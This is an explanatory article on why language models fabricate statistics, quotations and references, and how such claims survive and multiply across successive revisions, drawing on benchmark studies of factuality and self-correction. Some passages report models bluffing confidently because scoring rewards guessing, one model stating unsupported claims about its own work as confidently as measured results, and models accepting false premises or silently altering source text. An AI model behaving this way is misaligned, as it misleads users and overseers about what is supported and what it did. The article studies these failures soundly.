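# How fabricated claims survive and multiply when a language model revises its own drafts

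## Fabricated claims and writing by successive drafts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People who use these models to write reports, articles and briefings usually ask for revisions, such as a shorter version, a warmer one, or one with a summary at the top. The model builds each version from the one before it, so a statistic it made up in the first draft can remain in the last. A made-up statistic is one kind of *fabricated claim*, which is a specific statement, such as a figure, quotation or reference, that the model produced without a source.

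Suppose someone asks a model for a report on small clinics. The first draft contains the sentence "43% of clinics still keep their appointment book on paper", with no source. The model made the number up, and the true share is 29%. The person then asks for three revisions, first to shorten the report, then to make its tone more urgent, and then to add an executive summary, but nobody asks about the 43%.

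### How a model writes

*Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines a model's *context* as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The model uses its context to compute which token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) is likely to come next. It then adds one token, and the lengthened text becomes the context for the next.

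The ability comes from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are largely random, but they improve as training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, over millions of sentences. Several words could fill the gap, so the choice involves some chance, and the same question can get different answers.

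This procedure does not look up facts. The parameters hold patterns from the training text, which is why OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". A model can consult a source only if it has a tool, such as web search, and uses it. The search results are then added to the context like any other text. Without such a tool, the model puts a percentage in a sentence about paper appointment books because a percentage fits there, and "43%" reads as naturally as "29%".

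### Why the number comes out wrong

Most of what models write by predicting text is true, so prediction alone does not explain fabrication. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and they prove a lower bound on how badly:

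$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that contains errors, and err_sort is its error rate when sorting valid statements from random errors in an equal mix. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that would sound plausible. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For a person's birthday, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never mentioned the date, the model has no pattern to infer it from, and its sorting is close to a coin toss. Twice err_sort is then about one, so a model that answers at all will almost always be wrong.

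The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which occur many times. In how often it occurs, the share of small clinics with a paper appointment book is much closer to a birthday than to a capital.

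Invented references fit the rule less well. Publications tend to appear in many places, including web pages and other papers' bibliographies, yet models have been notorious for making them up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database does.

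The second stage, post-training, is supposed to stop the model from confidently stating falsehoods. But most of the leading tests that developers use to measure success give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance *p* of being right then scores *p* on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which answers nearly every question on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. This scoring favours specific bluffs, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". By the same logic, a draft says 43% where "many" would have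 been safer.

The first half of this account is better established than the second because it is a theorem, though one about models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues deny that fabrication is inevitable, since a program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates. The second half is an argument about incentives. Their experiment shows that the usual scoring penalises a technique for reducing false answers, and that scoring with stated penalties rewards it. They did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see whether it fabricates less. Fabrication rates have already fallen substantially since the early models. Web search also helps, but when a search finds nothing usable, the old scoring still rewards a guess.

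### False, unsupported, outdated, distorted

Researchers usually call all of this "hallucination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the word has no agreed definition and cites a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That word has the advantage of describing where a claim came from, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true or whether any evidence backs it.

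Suppose a survey next year finds that exactly 43% of the clinics use paper. The sentence in the draft was true all along, but it was still fabricated. Until the survey appeared, it was also an *unsupported claim*, one that the available evidence does not back, whether or not it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally distinguishes a reference text that fails to imply a claim from one that implies its opposite. A test of faithfulness to the reference would flag the 43% figure, but a test of truth would not, so a count of false claims would leave it out. Readers of the first draft still had no more reason to believe the figure than if it had been wrong.

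An *outdated claim*, by contrast, has a real source but is no longer true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that is asked who holds an office today and given a passage that names the previous holder. Copying that name would be faithful to the passage but false, and the correct name would have no support in the passage. A number from the model's memory is harder to classify. If the 43% comes from a real survey from fifteen years ago that was in the training text, it is outdated rather than fabricated, but the draft looks the same either way, and only someone who finds the survey can tell.

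A *distorted claim* starts out true and becomes false when it is reworded. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". Placeholders are harder to classify. An outline for the clinic report might read "say 40% on paper, check this", and the next draft might read "40% of clinics use paper". The new sentence distorts the outline by presenting a guess as a finding. It is also a fabricated claim that originated in the second draft, since the outline asserted nothing about the world, and this is the more useful way to classify it when counting claims.

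Whether a draft counts as faithful therefore depends on what it is compared with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition of the term must specify what counts as true, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. If the reference is the previous draft, a new draft that repeats its "43%" is faithful even if the figure is false. A check that compares drafts only with each other will catch distortions but miss every *inherited error*, a false claim carried over from an earlier draft.

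Readers can't tell unsupported claims from supported ones by their tone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a September 2026 working session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files, along with three unsupported claims about the study itself. For example, the model misdescribed what one of the scripts did and based a ranked list of likely reviewer objections on a study design it had not checked. It stated these claims as confidently as the measured numbers. The researcher noticed because parts of the model's account did not fit together. One session can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a draft can mix accurate and unsupported claims before a model revises it.

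### What a revision works from

Two choices define a revision: how much of the text the model writes again, and how much of the history its context holds.

In *regeneration*, the model writes the whole text again. It predicts every sentence anew, including those that were not meant to change, with the old draft as part of its context. A *local edit* changes only specified passages. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes how this works. The model first views the file or a range of its lines. It then sends an exact passage and a replacement, and ordinary software makes the swap. If the passage occurs in three places, the software should report an error and ask for a longer passage that occurs only once. To correct "43%" in a report that repeats it, the model must therefore edit each occurrence separately, and if it has viewed only lines 40 to 60, a "43%" on line 12 is not in its context.

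Local edits protect the surrounding text. *PatchWrite* (2026), which describes a tool for correcting AI-drafted papers line by line, reports that readers comparing sixteen pairs of short articles preferred the patched version every time when the facts had to stay the same. The test was small and used one model, but text that nobody rewrites cannot change. Local editing therefore preserves false sentences as well as true ones. Systems with editing tools also don't always make small edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave four models tools for reading and writing files and for running code, and the models still tended to write out whole files.

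Drafts are usually revised in a continued conversation. The person types "make it shorter" below the first draft, and the context then holds the original request, the draft and the new instruction. By the third revision, it holds three earlier versions of the report, all containing the 43% figure. The model normally stores nothing between these steps. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the software sends the full conversation again each time, and that the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model.

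The conversation history is not always complete. In long conversations, the system may replace older messages with a summary. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the context for its recent models but drops it by default for several older ones. If only the reasoning showed that 43% was a guess, that information may be gone by the second draft.

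In a *fresh session*, the model has no record of how the draft was written. This happens when somebody pastes the draft into a new conversation, or when an automated system passes on only the latest version. Laban and colleagues ran every edit in their experiments this way, giving the model only the current files and an instruction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) makes the same assumption for repeated correction of answers. The context then contains a finished-looking report with a percentage in it, and nothing to show whether a statistician or a language model supplied the number.

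Either kind of history can also feed an automatic loop in which the model drafts, criticises its draft and rewrites it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds while the wording improves.

### Keeping count

One identity covers all these cases. Let F be the number of false claims in a draft. Then

$$F_{\text{next}} = F_{\text{this}} - \text{removed} + \text{derived} + \text{new}$$

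A *derived error* is a false claim that the model inferred or calculated from an earlier false claim. A *new error* is a false claim that the revision introduces and that doesn't depend on an earlier one. New errors include true claims that rewording has made false, and the placeholder that became a finding. With some further invented details, the clinic report might read as follows.

| Draft | What happens | Removed | Derived | New | False claims |
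|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First version | "43%" and a made-up quotation from a clinic manager | | | | 2 |
| 2. Shorter | The quotation goes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. More urgent | "Some clinics lose referrals", which is true, becomes "Clinics routinely lose referrals", which is not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Executive summary | The region has 800 clinics, so the summary says that 344 use paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

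The count is of distinct claims. The summary may well repeat the 43%, which still counts as one claim, though an editor now has to find it in two places. A revision that changes "43%" to "nearly half" keeps the same claim, but one that changes it to "most clinics" replaces it with a new false claim derived from the first.

The total also doesn't show which false claims persist from draft to draft. Drafts 1 and 3 each contain two false claims, but only the 43% figure appears in both. *Survival probability* measures this persistence as the chance that a false claim in the first draft is still present after a given number of revisions.

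Research on whether models can correct their own answers uses similar accounting. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sorts answers by whether they were right before and after a revision. The change in accuracy is the number repaired minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of questions. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also separates the rate at which revision repairs wrong answers from the rate at which it spoils right ones. The separation matters because the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. In a made-up example, a model has 900 of 1,000 answers right, and revision spoils 5% of those while repairing 30% of the wrong ones. The model loses 45 right answers and gains 30, so its accuracy falls even though the repair rate is six times the spoiling rate.

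Unlike an exam, a report has no fixed list of questions, so a new draft can add claims that exam-style scoring doesn't count. The executive summary stated that 344 clinics use paper, and no earlier draft had given such a number, right or wrong. The 344 was derived from the 43% in the fourth draft, but if someone finds that percentage and deletes it everywhere, the 344 will still be in the report.

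## How often long first drafts contain fabricated claims

Researchers estimate the number of false claims in a first draft by splitting the text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check separately, and looking for evidence on each. Reported rates for recent models range from under 1% to well over 50%, largely because researchers ask for different kinds of writing and count different things as errors.

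### Counting claim by claim

Suppose the first draft of the clinic report contains this paragraph: "The region has 800 small clinics, and 43% of them still keep their appointment book on paper. Some clinics lose referrals. 'We can't afford to change,' says one manager. Patients deserve better."

A checker, usually another language model, first splits the paragraph into claims. This one has four, about the 800 clinics, the 43%, the lost referrals and the manager's remark. The checker sets aside "Patients deserve better" because it is an opinion. It then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so that "43% of them" becomes "43% of the region's small clinics", and searches for evidence. Suppose it finds an official register that lists 800 clinics, an audit that records lost referrals, and a survey that puts the share on paper at 29%, but no trace of the manager. Two of the four claims have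 support, so the paragraph's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that evidence supports, is 50%. The survey contradicts the 43%, while the checker has no evidence for or against the manager's remark. Many scoring systems count both claims as errors.

The best-known early version of this method is FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which checked each claim in a biography against a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true claim that FActScore marked as an error. A biography of Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. FActScore also had no step for rewriting claims to stand alone, and nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film.

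SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, added the rewriting step and replaced the single page with Google searches, five per claim by default. It came with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *IUQ* (2026). But SAFE uses only the snippets that a search returns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that it can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. VeriScore, also from 2024, scores only verifiable claims, so it doesn't penalise a text for its opinions, but its score covers only part of the text.

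These automatic judges make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies with the whole internet available. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims and SAFE on 84%. The researchers' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for what is left, agreed on 89%. Even that leaves a lot of room for error when few claims are false. If 2% of a draft's claims are false, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it will report an error rate of about 7%. A judge that flags only 1% of all claims can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the true ones, but it may still be missing false ones.

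### Recent models, with and without web search

OpenAI released two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. They show error rates on LongFact, which has separate sets of prompts about concepts and objects, and on FActScore's biographies.

Fan and colleagues built a much harder test from 950 questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generated two follow-up questions as the user, so each conversation had three answers. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim. Outside programming, the researchers ran 100 questions per field and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and field. Their judge read the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs.

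| Test | Model | Error rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, LongFact (concepts) | GPT-5 with reasoning | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, FActScore biographies | GPT-5 with reasoning | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, FActScore biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| Fan and colleagues, legal cases | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Fan and colleagues, legal cases | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
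| Fan and colleagues, research questions | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Fan and colleagues, research questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 29.6% |

Differences between models don't explain most of the gap between the two tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with reasoning and browsing made errors in under 1% of claims in five fields, including legal questions and academic essays. For the same model with search, Fan and colleagues found an average of 38% across their four fields. OpenAI used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted factual errors. Fan and colleagues chose specialised questions and failed a claim if its reference was wrong or the source did not support what the model attributed to it, so even a true statement failed if it had the wrong citation.

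In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and got its details right, but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Web search reduces such errors but leaves many. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source failed to back fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5. Many remained partly because the models could not open PDFs from the search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. On verdicts about whether a source backed a claim, the judge agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time, over some 120 claims, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Mistakes by the judge could therefore shift these rates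 by several points but could hardly account for them.

A model can also score well by saying little. A clinic report whose only claim was that "some clinics use paper" would have a factual precision of 100%. Huang therefore argues that researchers should measure informativeness separately from correctness. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* comes close by also counting the correct claims in each response. GPT-5 with reasoning got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3, while making almost as many correct claims per response (7.2 against 7.7). Fan and colleagues sampled the same number of claims from long and short answers, which makes the rates easier to compare but doesn't show what an answer left out.

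Newer models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop in errors, on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. OpenAI warns that neither test measures how often errors occur in ordinary use. The rates in the table are probably too high for the best models of late 2026, but we can't calculate a new rate for long reports from these relative improvements.

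Models also fabricate much less when they write from material they have been given. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models analyse company accounts and health data, and counted the findings that included information the data could not support. Most models produced no such findings, but they made up 4% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's findings. With the company accounts, models tended to attribute changes in the figures to real-world events, such as acquisitions, that the data did not mention. In the clinic report, the equivalent would be a correct figure followed by an invented reason for it.

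Long reports from *deep research agents*, systems that search the web over many steps before writing, appear to be much worse. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' conclusions with systematic reviews from the Cochrane database, which pool the evidence on medical questions. For three such agents, between 55% and 75% of conclusions, depending on the agent and the test setting, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. At least 96% contained at least one fact that the review did not support. Contradictions are stronger evidence of error, because an unsupported fact may come from a good study that the review left out. The second figure is therefore weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems.

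A fuller check would trace each claim to its citation and the cited passage, then assess whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that does all of this. *CompareDR* (2026) covers part of it. Its judge decides separately whether the report's own citation supports a claim and whether any of the available evidence does, and it is not allowed to treat a failure to retrieve a source as a contradiction. A benchmark on how research agents revise their reports, discussed under "What rewriting changes without being asked", also measured *citation faithfulness*, the share of cited claims that their sources support, in first drafts.

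### Invented references

References are easier to check than most claims because a publication either exists or doesn't. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that they found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. Many of the fabricated references combined real authors with titles that did not exist, so a familiar name did not show that a reference was real.

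Later results vary so much that an average would mean little. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports rates from 19.9% to 91.4% in experiments from 2023 to 2025, and a more recent comparison of 13 models, cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), found 14% to 95%. The rates depend on both the model and the definition of a fabricated reference. The BibTeX study distinguishes a reference to a paper that doesn't exist from a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors, year or title, and a count that includes the second kind will be higher.

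References with recent publication dates are also more likely to be fabricated. *GhostCite* (2026) grouped model-generated references by the year printed on them and found that 28% of those dated 2000 did not exist, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A model's training text includes little of the literature published just before its cutoff date and none published after it. A model without web search is therefore most likely to fabricate references when a user asks for "the latest research."

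Some invented references survive every revision. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found them in scientific manuscripts, spread in modest numbers across many papers rather than coming mainly from a few careless authors. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of language-model use also had more non-existent references, with a correlation of 0.44. The study covered only finished manuscripts, so it can't give the rate in first drafts.

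### Length, position and earlier errors

Longer texts contain more claims, and a larger share of those claims are wrong. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects at lengths from 100 to 500 words. In the biographies, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 500-word biography has more than eight times as many errors as a 100-word one.

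Later passages could be worse because earlier errors mislead the model. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false and had the model continue from there. In Harrison Ford's biography, for example, they changed his birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence dropped from 97% to 83%, but the precision of the rest did not fall. It was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

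The amount of preceding text does not seem to be a cause. When the model wrote anywhere from 100 to about 450 words on a person's early or personal life before a fixed section on their career, the career section stayed at roughly 92.5%.

Accuracy did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. Two 400-word texts that each covered one part of a person's life were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than two texts of the same length that each covered both parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its more reliable knowledge and then fills the remaining space with less certain details. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru said he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version falsely added that he was elevated to the post in 2009.

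So position matters mainly because models tend to put what they know best first. However, the evidence comes from one older model and texts of no more than 500 words, and the planted error was often a detail that little else in the text depended on, such as the exact day of someone's birth in a biography. A false number of clinics would cause further errors if the next paragraph used it in a calculation.

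Fan and colleagues blame earlier errors for some of the later ones in conversations. In the three fields where they checked citations, error rates rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared afterwards. This is direct evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that copying caused the whole rise. Follow-up questions may also have pushed the models into finer detail, where Zhao and colleagues would expect more errors. In programming, the error rate fell over the conversation. Users typically began with a broad request to build something and then asked for help with a particular function, which left less room for invention.

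### Obscure subjects and exact details

*LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, starting with one subject and moving outward to related ones. In an audit of 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects, the share of claims that evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects got further from the starting point, while the share that evidence contradicted stayed below 2%. Nearly all of the drop came from a rise in claims that nobody could verify.

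*LLMPEDIA* concludes from this that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, only more facts that outside sources don't cover. The numbers can't establish that, because true and invented claims are both labeled unverifiable when there is no evidence. The argument about birthdays in the previous section also implies that models guess more about obscure facts. But treating all the unverifiable claims as false would be just as bad a mistake, because it would exaggerate the problem.

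Where answers can be checked, obscurity does produce errors. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, as well as ones they had made up. The models gave more false answers about the obscure real works and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that training leaves a faint trace of an obscure title but none of an invented one, and that this faint trace makes a model more likely to guess.

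Requests for exact details add to the risk, because models usually answer them whether or not they know the answer. *FactNet* (2026) asked models 2,000 short questions about dates, relationships, quantities and places without giving them any sources. GPT-4o declined to answer only 2.8% of them, and it was least reliable on dates and relationships.

The effect of asking for citations is harder to isolate. Fan and colleagues found high error rates when models wrote detailed answers with references, but all their non-programming prompts required references, so they had no comparison. Asking a model to reason for longer had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with no reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. It also cited more sources when it reasoned more, from 647 different ones with no reasoning to 920 at the highest setting, and each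 could introduce another error.

### The chance of at least one false claim

A low error rate per claim can still leave most long drafts with an error somewhere. If each of *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent of one another, then

$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a draft contains 100 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Halving the error rate to 1% lowers that chance only to about 63%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says that error rates are far lower per claim than per response because most responses contain many claims. A developer can therefore truthfully report that 98% of claims are correct even when most long reports contain a false one.

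The 87% figure is too high if errors cluster. A 2% rate means an average of two errors per 100-claim draft. If errors are independent, faulty drafts contain about 2.3 errors on average. But if every faulty draft contained four, only half of all drafts would be faulty, since the total number of errors is the same.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found this kind of clustering when it tested three tools on questions about a set of documents. Of 40 responses, 12 contained fabrications. Four of Gemini's ten responses were faulty, with an average of four errors each. If those roughly 16 errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about eight responses. ChatGPT's errors were more spread out. Six of its fifteen responses were faulty, with an average of 1.5 errors each, and a random scatter would have affected about seven. The samples are too small to give a general correction.

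Differences in subject are one likely reason that errors cluster in some drafts. Suppose half of all drafts are about well-documented subjects and have an error rate of 0.5%, while the other half are about obscure ones and have a rate of 3.5%. In drafts of 100 claims, 39% of the first group and 97% of the second will contain at least one false claim. That makes 68% overall, compared with 87% if every draft had the average rate of 2%. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link between neighbouring errors, with a correlation of about 0.1 between one claim and the next and almost none between claims further apart. But they measured each biography against its own average, so their figure leaves out differences between biographies. Because of those differences, an editor who finds one invented statistic in a draft has good reason to suspect the rest of it.

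## Why a revision keeps a claim that nobody has checked

If someone asks a model to shorten the clinic report, the 43% figure will probably still be there afterwards, even if the model does exactly what the person asked. Four premises explain why:

1. The model writes the revision from the draft.
2. The request is about style, length or structure, so keeping the content is the correct response.
3. Nothing in the text shows which claims have a source.
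4. The model has no new evidence when it revises.

To remove the invented 43% and keep the true figure of 800 clinics, the model would have to respond to some difference between them. If the premises hold, it has no such difference to use, so it treats both figures the same way. The model may still cut the 43% when asked for a shorter text, but the figure's being false doesn't make it more likely to be cut. None of the premises holds in every case, and a revision might catch a false claim when one of them fails.

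### The draft as material

In the first draft, 43% was one of many percentages that would have fit the sentence. By the second draft, the number is already in the context, so the model is by far most likely to copy it, as it is with every other figure in the report.

Models don't copy perfectly. Laban and colleagues measured this with pairs of edits, one that transforms a document and one that undoes the change, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would end up with the original. After one pair, the best of 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% for similarity to the original, while GPT-4o scored 45.6%. Making a report sound more urgent is easier than rebuilding a ledger, so ordinary revisions probably lose less. A copying error can remove a false claim, but there is no reason to expect such errors to remove false claims more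 often than true ones.

The latest draft is also often only part of the context. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had language models write short articles from conflicting accounts of the same event, then used those articles as material for the next round. In one experiment, Liu replaced the false detail in the earlier articles with something vague, such as changing the location of a NASA briefing from Houston to "in one location". By the main judge's count, 35 or 36 of the next 48 articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, whether or not the earlier articles had been edited, because other accounts in the input still contained it. Liu could edit only about half of the earlier articles, so the result would understate any effect. Still, a user who deletes the 43% from the latest draft and continues the same conversation may have the same problem, since the older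 drafts still contain the figure.

### What the request asks for

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) describes proofreading, which deals with grammar, and correcting facts as separate, specialised stages of editing. A person who asks for a shorter or more urgent report has asked for neither. If the model changed 43% to 29% without saying so, the new number would be right, but the user would have no way of knowing that the report differed from the one they had read.

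Even instructions to correct facts can preserve an invented figure. *CLFEC* (2026), which deals with errors in Chinese professional writing, gives a proofreading prompt that asks the model to make as few edits as possible and to leave alone any error it can't identify with confidence. The rule is sensible, but a model that doesn't have the survey will leave the invented 43% in place.

Whether a model corrects an obvious falsehood depends partly on the request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as the idea that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises when given them alone, but between 10% and 80% when the same premises appeared in ordinary requests that mentioned the user's purpose, set a format or length, and discouraged extra comments.

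That drop overstates the effect of a single request, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of each request and counted a failure if the model went along with any of them. A second experiment, which is closer to a normal revision, added one element at a time and recorded how often a model treated the false premise as fact, without correcting or hedging it.

| Added to the false premise | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
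|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| A style instruction | 4.0% | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| A length limit | 9.0% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| A hint to add nothing extra | 12.0% | 1.4% | 28.7% |
| All of these, plus format and background | 30.0% | 4.0% | 60.0% |

The model matters as much as the request. Sonnet 4.5 almost never accepted a falsehood when the request contained a single ingredient, while DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted a quarter of them with only a length limit. Lack of space can't be the only reason, because Gemini 3 Flash accepted more false premises with a limit of 3,000 words than with a limit of 50, and far fewer with no limit. For GPT-5.1, however, the effect had nearly disappeared by 3,000 words. A short phrase can also have a large effect. GPT-5.1 accepted 18% of the false premises when the request only hinted that the user wanted no extras, and 61% when it also said there was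 no need to verify the basics.

Chen, Lin and colleagues argue that the models notice the error but fail to act on it. In one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the words of the false claim were about as improbable inside a request as they were alone, with a correlation of 0.96. This shows that the request did not much change how the model processed the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model had recognised the claim as false, since true statements can be improbable too.

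The models could usually correct each of these falsehoods when given it alone. Even then, a model can't correct an invented figure for the share of clinics that use paper, because nobody has taught it the true one.

### A number leaves no gap

The register of clinics supports the figure of 800 and nothing supports the 43%, but the two look alike on the page. If the draft had citations, a reader could at least see which claims lack one. But models also make up references, and a later revision may drop the real ones.

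A missing number would attract more attention than a wrong one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small open models arithmetic problems that lacked the information needed to answer them, and attached an unsupported statement to each question. One problem omitted the price of some goods. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied and answered $42. The problem supported neither statement, but the second supplied the missing price.

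With a usable statement, the share of responses that flagged the problem as unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points across the four models. The models still flagged between 47% and 84% of these cases, so a usable figure doesn't completely stop them from checking. Madiraju points out that accepting the price is partly reasonable, because people in conversation normally accept what the other person stipulates.

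That excuse doesn't apply to another of Madiraju's experiments, in which one model continued a worked solution after someone had tampered with an intermediate value. The model still reached the right answer 98% of the time when the value was missing near the end, but 35% of the time when a wrong value stood in its place. Across the whole experiment, it flagged only about a third of the wrong values, although it could have checked them against the problem. If the clinic report said "[figure to come] of clinics still keep their appointment book on paper", the model or the user would probably stop to ask for the figure, but with "43%" there, the sentence looks finished.

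### When the model knows better

A model always has some evidence to use when it revises a draft, because it can draw on what it learned in training. It sometimes uses this to correct the draft without being asked. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour as a fault. If a student's essay says that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, someone who asks for a summary wants to know that the student wrote this. A summary that calls Confucius Chinese without noting the change misreports the essay, even though it is factually correct.

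The researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names, places and other entities with wrong ones. For a *soft* replacement, they made small random changes to the numbers that represent a name inside a language model, then took the word nearest to the result. For a *hard* replacement, they had GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They then asked various models to summarise each text or to rephrase it "while preserving its meaning", and used software to search the output for the true and false names.

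| Model | Soft: true name restored | Soft: false name kept | Hard: true name restored | Hard: false name kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1.2% | 40.8% | 1.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.6% | 39.9% | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.4% | 32.6% | 2.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4% | 56.2% | 1.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 51.8% |

In most of the remaining cases, neither name appeared. The software matched only exact strings, so it couldn't distinguish a name the model had dropped from one it had shortened or replaced with a third name.

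Larger models generally corrected more, which fits the idea that they know more. OpenAI's reasoning models were an exception: o1 restored under 1% of the softly replaced names when rephrasing, while the smaller o4-mini restored 5%. These are all older models, and if the trend with size has continued, the best models of 2026 may correct more than GPT-4o did.

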